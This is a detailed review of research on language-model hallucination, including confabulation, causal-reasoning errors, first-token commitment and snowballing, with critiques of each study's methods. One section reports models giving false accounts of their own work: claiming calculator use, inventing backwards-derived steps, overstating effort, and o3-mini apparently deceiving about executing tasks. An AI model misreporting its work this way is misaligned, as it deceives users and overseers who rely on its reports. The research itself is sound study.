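Suppose a model is asked for an African researcher in machine learning. It gives Bengio a probability of 0.50 without the word "African" and 0.40 with it, and gives a researcher from Senegal 0.01 without the word and 0.05 with it. Greedy decoding picks Bengio. The method picks the researcher from Senegal, because adding "African" raised that researcher's probability fivefold. On one set of overshadowed facts, the method raised Llama-2's accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training, so the model must have contained at least some of the missing answers.

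### Association rather than fame

A person's fame is a poor guide to where these errors will occur. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one was the more famous. This doesn't conflict with the law, because $P$ counts how often an answer occurs with the words it shares with the question, and a little-known scientist can have a very strong link to one institution or award.

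*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise attributes wrong names to the relative strength of competing associations rather than to rarity. A model may answer each part of a question correctly on its own but choose the wrong person when the parts appear together. To find the phrase responsible, the study replaces candidate phrases with neutral ones that keep the sentence's form, because deleting words can change the grammar as well as the association. In the question about North Korea, for example, "a certain country" could replace the country's name. If the model then stopped naming a politician as a singer, the country's name would be the likely trigger.

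## Stories, explanations and missing causes

A familiar kind of story may lead a model to invent a cause, just as a familiar phrase can lead it to the wrong name. Suppose a model has learned that a ship left port in March and that its owners went bankrupt in June. A list can state these facts separately, but a story or an explanation usually connects them, so a model writing either might add a storm or a lost cargo that no record mentions. The hypothesis is that models fill in missing causes and events because they tend to produce coherent accounts.

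Psychiatrists use "confabulation" for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) apply the word to language models' tendency to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story, filling any gaps with plausible inventions. They see some value in this tendency, because people also use stories to make sense of their experience.

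### Do hallucinated replies read more like stories?

Sui and colleagues measured narrativity, the degree to which a text reads like a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories, and used its predicted probability of "story" as the score. They then scored the replies in three conversation datasets already labelled for hallucination. The table shows the average scores.

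| Dataset | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | no such label | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies had the highest average score for story-likeness in every dataset. They scored about half a standard deviation above truthful replies in FaithDial and BEGIN, but only about a tenth above in HaluEval, the only one of the three in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies. The most story-like replies in HaluEval were not mainly hallucinations, as the top quarter of truthful replies scored above 0.768 and the top quarter of hallucinated ones above 0.759.

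The researchers also fitted a model that predicts from a reply's narrativity score $x$ whether it is at least partly hallucinated:

$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.368 + 0.631x)}}$$

When the score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, this probability rises from 66% to 69%. With 43,842 replies, even this small difference is statistically significant, but the score is of little use for judging a single reply.

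Narrativity is only correlated with hallucination here, and much of the association could come from how the datasets were built. People wrote the original FaithDial replies, so that dataset mostly shows how people chat. A reply counts as hallucinated if the passage supplied with the conversation doesn't support it. If the passage is about bicycles, "My brother taught me to ride" counts as a hallucination even if it's true, and it also reads like a story. The truthful group includes generic and uncooperative replies, which contain little narrative.

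Sui and colleagues also compared hallucinated FaithDial replies with versions that annotators had edited to match the passage, and found that the originals were more story-like. Both versions reply to the same conversation, but the annotators may have removed the story while removing the unsupported claim. To test whether the story form leads to invention, an experiment would have to change the form and check whether the number of unsupported claims changes.

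### Switching off story features

In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed the model instead. They defined narrativity as the average of three ratings, each from 1 to 5. Agency is how strongly a text centers on characters who act and experience things, event sequencing is how clearly events follow one another in time, and world building is how easily a reader can imagine the setting.

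To find the parts of a model that respond to narrativity, the researchers ran it on 13,530 short passages that other language models had rated for narrativity. The passages came from 18 genres, ranging from fables to legal texts. The researchers kept each component whose average activity on a passage had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the passage's rating. The clearest results came from sparse autoencoder features, which Ferrando and colleagues also used to study familiar names. The method selected 2,529 features in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B, less than 1% of the total in each.

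The researchers then switched off the selected set $S$ by subtracting its contribution from the hidden state $x$ at each token:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the activity of feature $j$ and $d_j$ is its direction. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen features, repeating this with ten random sets.

The ablation made text less story-like. When the models wrote stories and explanations on 90 topics, the texts' agency ratings fell by 1.86 points for Gemma and 1.53 for Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 after random ablation. The other two ratings fell by 1.0–1.4 points. Three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama stories without knowing which was which, and in 78 pairs the majority judged the story from random ablation more story-like. In one example, Llama's original story about repairing a bicycle had a rider who swerved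 and hit a pothole. With only the agency features switched off, the text began "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience".

If these features also help models fill gaps with invented content, switching them off should make false answers less likely. Liu and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks of hallucination or confabulation. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to random ablation, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals. The last row is a story comprehension test.

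| Benchmark | What the model has to prefer | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A true answer over common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | A reply the passage supports over one it doesn't | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | Every supported reply over every other reply | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |
| XStoryCloze (English) | The sensible ending to a short story | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |

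Only TruthfulQA moved clearly in the predicted direction, and the gains were only about 20 of its 817 questions. Both models also started close to chance, scoring 25.0% and 28.9% when guessing would give 22.6%. The false answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, which a model can pick up from its training text without inventing anything. On FaithDial, Gemma got worse. The drop on story endings shows that the ablation was strong enough to change answers in a test of this kind, so a weak intervention doesn't explain the mixed results.

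The benchmarks' format may better explain the results. In all three hallucination tests, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each ready-made reply, adjust it for length, and count the most probable reply as the model's choice. The model never writes a reply itself. If the ready-made replies include a mutiny but no storm, a model that would have invented a storm to explain the ship owners' bankruptcy might still assign the true reply the highest probability. Liu and colleagues say that testing the idea properly would require ablated models to write freely.

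Such a test would have its own difficulties. Some of the selected features seem to respond to surface style, and the automatic descriptions of two of the most strongly correlated features mention punctuation and sentence endings. The ablation also sometimes made Llama give short replies such as "I don't know what to write about a disappearance." An ablated model might therefore invent less only because it says less, so researchers would have to count inventions per claim as well as per reply.

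### Usual causes in place of stated ones

Models can also get a cause wrong even when the text states it. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, gave models short texts based on known chains of causes and asked whether one event had caused another. In one, an art exhibition led to a wine tasting, which made a charity fundraiser possible, but the text described the fundraiser first. Models did well when the text described causes before their effects. When the order was reversed, they often took the event mentioned first as the cause, and long texts made this worse.

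In other texts, the order was normal but the cause was unusual. One causal chain led from streambank erosion to higher prices. The table shows how accurate the answers were when the stated causes agreed or conflicted with what the model would have predicted.

| Text and method | Agreed | Conflicted |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, direct answer | 99.8% | 67.2% |
| Real sentences, direct answer | 90.9% | 52.1% |
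| Real sentences, step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| Real sentences, answer read from an extracted chain | 97.9% | 93.2% |

For the last row, the model only wrote out the whole chain of causes, and the researchers read the answer from it. The high accuracy suggests that the model could find the stated causes but relied on its expectations when asked about two events directly. In the experiments with reversed order, the benefit disappeared when the model was given both the text and the chain it had extracted.

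Part of the gap may come from the answer key, which assumes that each event in a chain causes everything after it. In one text made of real sentences, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are then described as the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The second sentence can't be about the same accidents, so a careful reader might reject the link, but the key still counts fatigue as a cause of those injuries. Answers read from the chain match the key only because they rely on the same assumption. But accuracy also dropped by more than 30 points on the texts written by a model, where the sentences fit together better, so poorly connected sentences can't explain the whole effect.

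None of these answers contains an invented event, but they suggest that a model would fill a gap with the cause that usually goes with such an effect. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, reports something similar in a practical task. A language model tried to speed up programs over ten rounds, each time choosing a change and explaining why it should work. The changes helped 72% of the time, but the explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. In one case, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%.

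The pattern reversed when the model adjusted the training settings of neural networks. Only 60% of its changes helped, but 90% of its explanations matched the measurements. Chacón Sartori suggests that the measurements in this task contain more information about the real causes, whereas for program speed the model has to rely on common advice from its training text. That advice often works, but not necessarily for the reason the model gives.

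The two tasks also differ in how many changes the model can choose from and how much established advice exists, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of better measurements. A wrong hypothesis is not a fabrication, but it would be one if the model later reported a drop in cache misses that never happened.

### Invented accounts of the model's own work

Models sometimes report events of that kind. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to solve a problem that included cos(23423), which the model can't compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had no access to one. Its attribution graph, though incomplete, showed no sign of a real calculation, which suggests that the number was a guess. Haiku therefore seems to have invented both the number and an event that explained where it came from.

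In another version, the user claimed to have calculated the answer by hand and gotten 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed Haiku working backwards, using 4 and 5 to get a cosine of 0.8. Haiku's reply then presented the steps in the usual order, as if the cosine had led to the answer.

The researchers tested this in two ways. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. Changing the user's suggested answer also changed Haiku's working, which consistently ended at the suggested answer. Because the calculation stayed the same while the suggestion changed, this is good evidence that the suggestion caused the invented step. On a problem Haiku could solve, involving the square root of 0.64, it reached the right answer regardless of the suggestion.

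This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, since the model had a beginning and an end and made up a middle that connected them. But it may have made up the middle to agree with the user rather than to give a coherent account, and the attribution graphs can't show which. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't estimate how common they are.

OpenAI's o3 has also misdescribed its own work. One user reported that it claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read some documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. The user argued that this made little sense as a lie, because anyone would rather report the faster time. But a person given the same documents might truthfully have said it, so the model may have been filling in the details of a human worker's account.

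Halstead and Westover describe cases that look more deliberate. They gave o3-mini tasks beyond its abilities, such as carrying out an algorithm exactly as written and giving the result. The model sometimes claimed to have done so, and they found signs of intentional deception in its written reasoning. They suggest that OpenAI's training method could produce this behavior, but also propose other explanations and experiments to tell them apart.

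The written reasoning can help separate the two kinds of case. A model that writes that it hasn't run the code and then reports a result isn't filling a gap unknowingly, and neither was the model that noted a missing Wi-Fi module and then told the user that the radio was on. If the reasoning contains no such note, or the model doesn't write any reasoning, either explanation for the fabrication remains possible.

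### Prompts that join unrelated ideas

A user can also ask for a connection that doesn't exist. In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) told six models that he wanted to combine the periodic table with tarot cards into a scientific method of prediction, and asked where to start. In the control prompt, he said he was interested in both subjects and asked for their similarities and differences. OpenAI's o3 then rated each reply for "hallucination or speculative reasoning" from 0 to 10.

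The replies to the first prompt got significantly higher ratings. DeepSeek suggested pairing the Fool card with hydrogen and the World with uranium, and o3 rated that reply an 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro objected that science can't test how tarot is supposed to work, and its reply got a 2 or 3. A third prompt combined two compatible subjects, a type of mathematical tiling and traditional crafts. Its replies scored even lower than the control, so Sato concludes that the problem is forced combinations of incompatible ideas, not combinations in general.

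The ratings don't show that the first prompt caused more fabrication, though. Pairing the Fool with hydrogen is a proposal, which can be silly without being a false statement of fact. DeepSeek's reply also made a checkable claim, that many tarot cards already have ties to alchemy. The scale doesn't separate proposals from factual claims, so a reply full of open speculation could score 9 while one with an invented but believable historical source could score 2. Because o3 rated plausibility from the text alone, its ratings may miss the most convincing fabrications.

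The statistics are also weaker than they look. Sato collected three replies per model to the first prompt and had o3 rate each five times, then treated these as 15 separate results. If two ratings of the same reply have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

$$1 + (5-1)\rho$$

At $\rho = 0.8$ the factor is 4.2, so the 15 ratings are equivalent to fewer than four independent ones. o3 also wrote some of the replies. Finally, the task in one prompt was to propose a new method and in the other to make a comparison, so even with better scoring, the experiment couldn't show whether joining the ideas or asking for something new caused the difference.

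### A list, a story and an explanation

A more direct test of the hypothesis would be to request the same facts as a list, a story and a causal explanation, then check every claim. Liu and colleagues did something similar with 450 pairs of prompts, such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". But they scored the results for narrativity, not truth, and many of their topics involve no specific facts to get wrong. Someone who asks for a story about a teacher expects fiction, so an invented teacher isn't a fabrication.

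In the comparison by Sathyanathan and colleagues, almost all the fabricated evidence they found was in articles and reports rather than in answers to questions. However, the prompts for those articles and reports also required support for a false claim, so the form of the text wasn't the only difference.

A better experiment would use real events that are well documented except for their causes. Each prompt would ask for a true account and let the model say that something is unknown. Checkers would see one claim at a time, so they couldn't tell whether it came from a story or a list, and would record whether it was about a cause, a motive or something else. The experiment would also need to compare fabrications per claim, because the texts may differ in length. A story with three invented claims out of 30 has more fabrications than a list with one out of 10, but the rate is the same.

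The experiment would also need a second kind of list, with "cause" as one of its headings, because an explanation has to say something about the cause, while an ordinary list can leave it out. If models invented causes in stories and explanations but wrote "unknown" under the heading, the need for a connected account would be the likely trigger. If they invented just as many causes under the heading, being asked for a cause would be enough to prompt the invention.

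## The first words of an answer

When a model samples its answers, the same prompt can produce a right answer on one attempt and a fabricated one on the next. The difference may come from the first words of the answer.

### One prompt, two outcomes

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) gave 61 unfinished sentences and questions to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and sampled 20 completions of each at a temperature of 0.7. A program searched each completion for expected phrases and labelled it correct, wrong or neither. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times. The other 17 were wrong and typically named Yangon, the largest city.

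A prompt counted as mixed if at least two completions were correct and at least two were wrong. This was true of 27 prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Mixed | Wrong completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up things, such as the "Krasnov Effect" | 22 | 8 | 89% |
| False premises | 14 | 12 | 50% |
| Facts | 14 | 4 | 23% |
| Arithmetic, common misconceptions and linked facts | 11 | 3 | 6% |

Akarlar reports that 13 of the 14 prompts with false premises were mixed, but the full results list only 12 that meet the definition, and the total of 27 is correct only if the count is 12. By either count, nearly all of the false-premise prompts led to both correct and wrong completions. For example, "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," led to ten of each.

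The labels are crude. For the prompt about the 13th President of the United States, 18 of the 20 completions were labeled neither correct nor wrong. For prompts about made-up things, the only right answer to search for is a denial, which a model can word in many ways. Akarlar also takes a mixed prompt as evidence that the model has the knowledge, but two correct completions in 20 can be luck.

To find out when correct and wrong completions separate, Akarlar compared the model's average next-token probabilities in the two groups, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

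$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

This measure is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows the more they differ. It was zero before the first token, as it must be with identical prompts. After one token, it had passed the study's threshold of 0.5 in 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a true or false answer almost immediately.

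The study's method partly guarantees that result. Once one completion starts with Naypyidaw and another with Yangon, the model is continuing two different texts, so its next predictions will differ. Two correct answers that open differently would also diverge, but the study doesn't compare such pairs. Many of the prompts also stop where the answer belongs, so the first token is part of the answer. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split, not its cause. The completions also don't always split at the first token. In the published Amazon example, both begin with "it" and first differ at the next word.

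### How much the prompt alone predicts

Akarlar also trained a probe on the model's hidden states at the end of each prompt. The probe predicted how often the model would go wrong on prompts left out of the probe's training, with a correlation of 0.776 between predicted and actual rates. This suggests that much of the risk is already set before the model writes its first word.

However, the probe may only be recognizing the kind of prompt. The correlation was −0.20 within the false-premise prompts and −0.05 within those about made-up things, so the probe did not separate riskier prompts from safer ones in either group. Among factual prompts the correlation was 0.45, which could be due to chance. A simpler method is to use the published counts to predict that each prompt will have the average error rate of the others in its category. Its correlation is about 0.84, higher than the probe's.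 The probe therefore gives no more warning than a reader would get from noticing that a prompt mentions a made-up thing.

### Copying hidden states between completions

To test causation, Akarlar used activation patching on eight of the mixed prompts. While the model processed the first token it had written, Akarlar replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state from another completion of the same prompt, then let the model continue. Correction means copying the state from a correct completion into a wrong one, and corruption means the reverse. Each of the model's 28 layers had 24 trials in each direction, three per prompt.

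| Test | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, best layer | Wrong | 87.5% |
| Corruption, average of all layers | Wrong | 68.5% |
| Correction, best layer | Correct | 33.3% |
| Correction, average of all layers | Correct | 16.0% |
| State from a correct completion of another prompt | Correct | 12.5% |
| State from another wrong completion | Correct | 12.5% |
| No patch, new sample | Correct | 10.4% |

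Akarlar concludes that a model can easily move into a false answer but has trouble returning to a correct one. The evidence that correction works is weak. It succeeded in 8 of 24 trials (33.3%, with an uncertainty range of 18% to 53%). That rate differs significantly from the 10.4% baseline (p = 0.025), but not quite from the rate after patching in another prompt's state (p = 0.056).

It is also the best result from 28 layers, and Akarlar didn't correct for choosing the best. If every layer had a true rate of 16%, a given layer would reach 8 of 24 about 2.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 28 independent layers would do so is

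$$1 - (1 - 0.028)^{28} \approx 0.55$$

The baseline may also be too low. In the first experiment, even the eight mixed prompts with the fewest correct completions averaged 16% correct, the same as the average correction rate.

Akarlar argues that correction needs sustained intervention, because patching layer 20 at one token corrected 12.5% of completions, while patching it at four consecutive tokens corrected 33.3%. But two other runs of the one-token patch corrected 20.8% and 29.2%, and the higher of these is only one trial short of the four-token result.

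Corruption rates are much higher, but they have no control of their own. New samples on these prompts were correct only about a tenth of the time, and nearly all the rest were wrong or unclassifiable. A patch that only erased the effect of a good start could therefore produce wrong answers very often, whatever state it copied in. Copying a state from one correct completion into another would show how much of the damage comes from patching itself.

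Even a real gap between the two rates might not mean that false answers are more stable. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying a state from a good run into a bad one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the good behavior, while the reverse tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a correct answer requires two parts of the model to work together. Breaking either part would lose the answer, but if both were broken, repairing only one wouldn't restore it. Corruption would then succeed more often than correction even if false answers were no more stable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) similarly notes that a successful patch identifies one way to change the output, and other parts of the model may be able to do the same.

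### The basin account

Akarlar explains the results using basins of attraction, an idea from the study of dynamical systems. A basin of attraction is a region from which a system moves towards the same end state, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. In this account, a false answer has a deeper basin than a true one.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, give basins a formal definition. They run a model on uninformative text, such as "The" or "Hello", and average its hidden states at each layer to get a reference point. The basin at that layer is every hidden state within a distance $r$ of this point. If each later layer shrinks the distance by at least a factor of $\alpha < 1$, then after $k$ layers

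$$\text{distance} \le \alpha^k r$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, ten layers reduce the distance to at most 11% of $r$. Information about the question fades from the hidden state, and the model writes fluent text that no longer depends on the question.

The mathematics assumes that layers shrink the distance in this way, so it isn't evidence that they do. It also describes the hidden state getting stuck as it passes through the layers for a single token, whereas in Akarlar's valleys the model gets stuck over the course of an answer. And losing track of the question is a poor explanation for Yangon, because Yangon, though wrong, does answer that particular question.

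Cherukuri and Varshney tested how well the position of a hidden state separates true from false answers. On short factual questions from the HaluEval benchmark, three of four small models had an AUROC of at least 0.98, compared with 0.66–0.68 on summaries. They conclude that the separation is clearest when a question has one right answer and weaker for common misconceptions. In two larger models the pattern reversed, and the AUROC was 0.57 and 0.70 on the factual questions and 0.94 on misconceptions. They also shifted hidden states towards those of false answers and found that the probability of hallucination rose. In most of their analyses, though, that probability comes from a classifier applied to hidden states, so the test is close to circular. They used only five prompts for the version that intervenes while the model is writing.

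### Probability on the right answer

Output probabilities show the first step more directly. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined how much probability Qwen and Llama models gave the right answer as they started to write a wrong one. The models answered short factual questions with greedy decoding, which removes chance from the choice of words.

One answer can begin with several different tokens, so they added up the probabilities of all of them. If $S_c$ is the set of tokens that can begin an accepted form of the correct answer $c$, the mass on that answer is

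$$P_{\text{mass}}(c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} p(v \mid \text{question})$$

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" 0.131, and rarer forms brought the total for the right answer to 0.501. The most probable token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.312. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, so it chose "Mos" even though more than half of the probability was on the right answer.

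Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the model assigned a probability of at least 0.2 to the right answer. Across nine instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow users' requests), 16% to 47% of errors were commitment failures, and the share rose with model size. The Llama results also include base models of the same sizes, which lack that further training.

| Llama model | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | Commitment failures, share of errors, instruction-tuned | Commitment failures, share of errors, base |
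|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14.8% | 16% | 18% |
| 3B | 31.4% | 28% | 27% |
| 8B | 32.8% | 33% | 27% |
| 70B | 44.7% | 47% | 40% |

The share more than doubles in the base models too, although Yeom and colleagues attribute the trend to instruction tuning. The two kinds of model differ in how much probability they give a wrong first token when it is more likely than the right answer's tokens. In the instruction-tuned models, this probability rises with size, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In most of the base models, it stays near 0.30. Instruction tuning thus seems to make larger models favor a wrong token more strongly when they choose one, but these figures don't show that it makes them err despite knowing the answer.

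### A shared first token

The 16–47% figure may also overstate what the models know. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model began with a token that fits the right answer but then gave a different answer. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, the measure counts the probability of "Adam" towards Adam Smith, although the model may have favored Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

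In 77–83% of these cases in the largest instruction-tuned models, the model's answer matched an accepted answer for at least two tokens. Yeom and colleagues give the example of George Washington Carver in place of George Washington. But they describe their grading as substring matching against the accepted answers, which would normally accept any reply containing "George Washington". So it's unclear how many of these answers name a different person or thing, and how many are correct but in a form that the grading missed.

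The Saint Basil's example belongs to the remaining 20%, in which the first token fits no form of the right answer. These cases make up only 2.9–10.2% of all errors. Even here, splitting the probability among spellings is rarely the main problem in large instruction-tuned models. Nearly all of the right answer's probability is usually on one token, and the wrong token is more probable. When the researchers added up the probabilities of the spellings before choosing, they recovered only 1.8–2.4% of these cases in the two largest instruction-tuned models and 5.7–6.7% in the matching base models.

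When a model answers in a full sentence, the decisive token usually comes later than the first word. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 sentence-length replies and located the point where each began to name its answer. Entropy peaked at exactly that point in only 20% of replies, so it is a poor way to find where the answer begins. The study is inconsistent about how much probability the right answer has at that point in replies that turned out wrong. The main text gives an average of 0.77, but an appendix describes these replies as having almost none at any step.

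### Supplying the first token

If the first token decides the answer, supplying the right one should fix many errors. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested this on 16 open models by starting each reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. The title refers to how people who can't quite recall a word often find it once they hear its first sound.

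For their main results, they kept only answers of at least two tokens, because the hint would be the whole of a one-token answer. Another language model graded the replies and agreed with labels checked by a researcher on 93% of a sample of 200. The table shows the weakest and strongest model of each family on three sets of English questions.

| Model | Errors the hint corrected | Correct answers the hint spoiled |
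|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The hint corrected the largest share of errors, 48.6%, in Llama-3.2 3B. The share was between 40% and 50% for all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of them. It worked best when the model had already ranked the right token highly. On average, it corrected 65.5% of errors in which that token was the model's second to fifth choice, and 30.3% of those in which it ranked below 1,000th.

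These results also raise doubts about the earlier grading. Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 91% of the questions from TriviaQA and 54% of those from Natural Questions here, but only 44.7% in the earlier study, which drew on the same two datasets. The prompts differed, but strict matching may have marked many correct answers as wrong. Such answers would usually begin with the right token, so they would count as commitment failures.

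### Recall or a good hint

A first token also reveals information about the answer. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris when told that it starts with P. The hint helped more when the token was longer, and less in Russian and Arabic, where the first token is often a single letter. At least part of the gain therefore comes from the information in the token.

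Sok and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by testing each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of an answer to another question of the same type. They focused on questions where the right token was outside the model's likely choices, and compared pairs in which the two tokens had similar probabilities. A model that was only using the first token to narrow its guess should be equally confident after either one. All four models they tested were more confident after the right token, but only in 60–67% of cases, when chance would be 50%. This is good evidence of some partial knowledge across many questions, but we can infer little from it about any single question.

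They also let two Llama models reason through each question 16 times without a hint. The 8-billion-parameter model was right at least once on 77% of the questions where the hint had fixed its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had initially got wrong. One success in 16 is a lenient standard. The hint also fixed 27% of the errors that the model never solved in 16 attempts, but the first letters may have made some of those answers easy to guess.

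Wrong first tokens make wrong answers more likely. Starting the answer with a random token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. Starting it with a plausible token, taken from the model's own likely choices, lowered Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 66.3% to 51.7%. But the model still answered more than half of these questions correctly after a start that didn't match the expected answer, so a poor first token evidently doesn't always lead to a false answer. Some of those starts may have suited another form of the answer, as "St" does for "Saint".

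The hint can't be a remedy because it requires knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues looked for a substitute by making Llama-3.1 8B start its answer with each of 36 letters and digits in turn. For 64.2% of questions, at least one of the 36 answers was correct, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model had originally started with the wrong character, it continued the right one more confidently than a typical alternative in 83% of cases, but more confidently than its original wrong one in only 40%. The researchers conclude that choosing the right start requires evidence from outside the model, such as a search result.

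## Long answers in which one false claim follows another

After a language model commits to a wrong answer, it can go on to support that answer with false claims that it recognizes as false when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues call this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number, it answered that it isn't, because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate chat, GPT-4 correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

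"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" reports a test of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions in three equal groups. Some asked whether a number was prime, some whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and some whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and explained afterwards. ChatGPT got 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 got 16.6%. The researchers then took the false claim from each wrong explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

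A model has to choose its first word in a single pass through its layers, which leaves too little computation to search for factors or trace a route. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question moved the answer to the end of the response. The models then got every senator question right, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on prime questions and 30% on flight questions. But in about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still reached a wrong answer, its reasoning included a snowballed claim.

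The recognition figures may overstate how well the models detect false claims. To reject a false claim, a model had to answer "no" to a question such as whether 13 divides 9677, so a model that tends to answer "no" to specific questions would score well even if it recognized few errors. Reasoning first also delays the answer and gives the model more steps to compute it, and either change could matter. The experiment therefore shows that many of these false claims were avoidable, but it is weaker evidence that the first word caused them.

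### Errors by position in the answer

Biographies and other long factual answers contain many claims, so researchers can compare early ones with late ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, did this for 11 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, none of which reasoned before answering. A Claude model split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. Chakrabarti counted a claim as false if the search didn't support it, so the count of false claims may include true ones that are hard to verify.

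He then estimated the probability $p(x)$ that a claim is false at position $x$, which runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = a + bx + u$$

Here $u$ is a separate adjustment for each answer, because some topics are harder than others. He measures degradation by the relative rise, $[p(1)-p(0)]/p(0)$. The table shows the results for biographies written by the Qwen3 models, and its last two columns show the relative rise converted into ordinary rates.

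| Model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 97.0% | 1.6% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 5.8% | 95.3% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.5% | 38.7% | 92.2% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.8% | 127.2% | 35.9% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.8% | 229.6% | 45.5% | 31.7 |

The largest model degrades the most over the course of an answer, in both percentage points and relative terms. But even its last claims are false less than half as often as the smallest model's first ones, so it is far more reliable throughout. These results don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger language models are less reliable.

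The steady growth in the relative rise also comes partly from how he measures it. A rate of 97.0% can't rise by more than about 3% of itself, whereas a rate of 13.8% could rise by over 600%. Measured in percentage points, the rise shows no steady trend among the four larger models. The odds of a false claim grow most for the 4-billion-parameter model, about 5.9-fold over an answer, compared with 5.2-fold for the largest model and 3.0-fold for the 14-billion-parameter one.

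The two largest models give the headline some support. On biographies, Qwen3-32B starts with a slightly lower error rate than Qwen3-14B but ends with one about ten percentage points higher. On topics from real chatbot conversations, about 85% of its claims are false by the end, compared with 70% for Qwen3-14B. But the uncertainty is large. The relative rise in the error rate on biographies could be anywhere from 150% to 309% for the larger model and from 67% to 187% for the smaller one. On a third benchmark, LongFact++, which has the most prompts, the final error rate fell with every increase in model size, from about 72% to 28%.

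### The next claim after a false one

If false claims lead to more false claims, they should occur in clusters. Chakrabarti compared how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one. The ratio of these rates is the relative risk. He left out answers whose claims were all true or all false, because in those the model may have known the whole topic or none of it.

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk |
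|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

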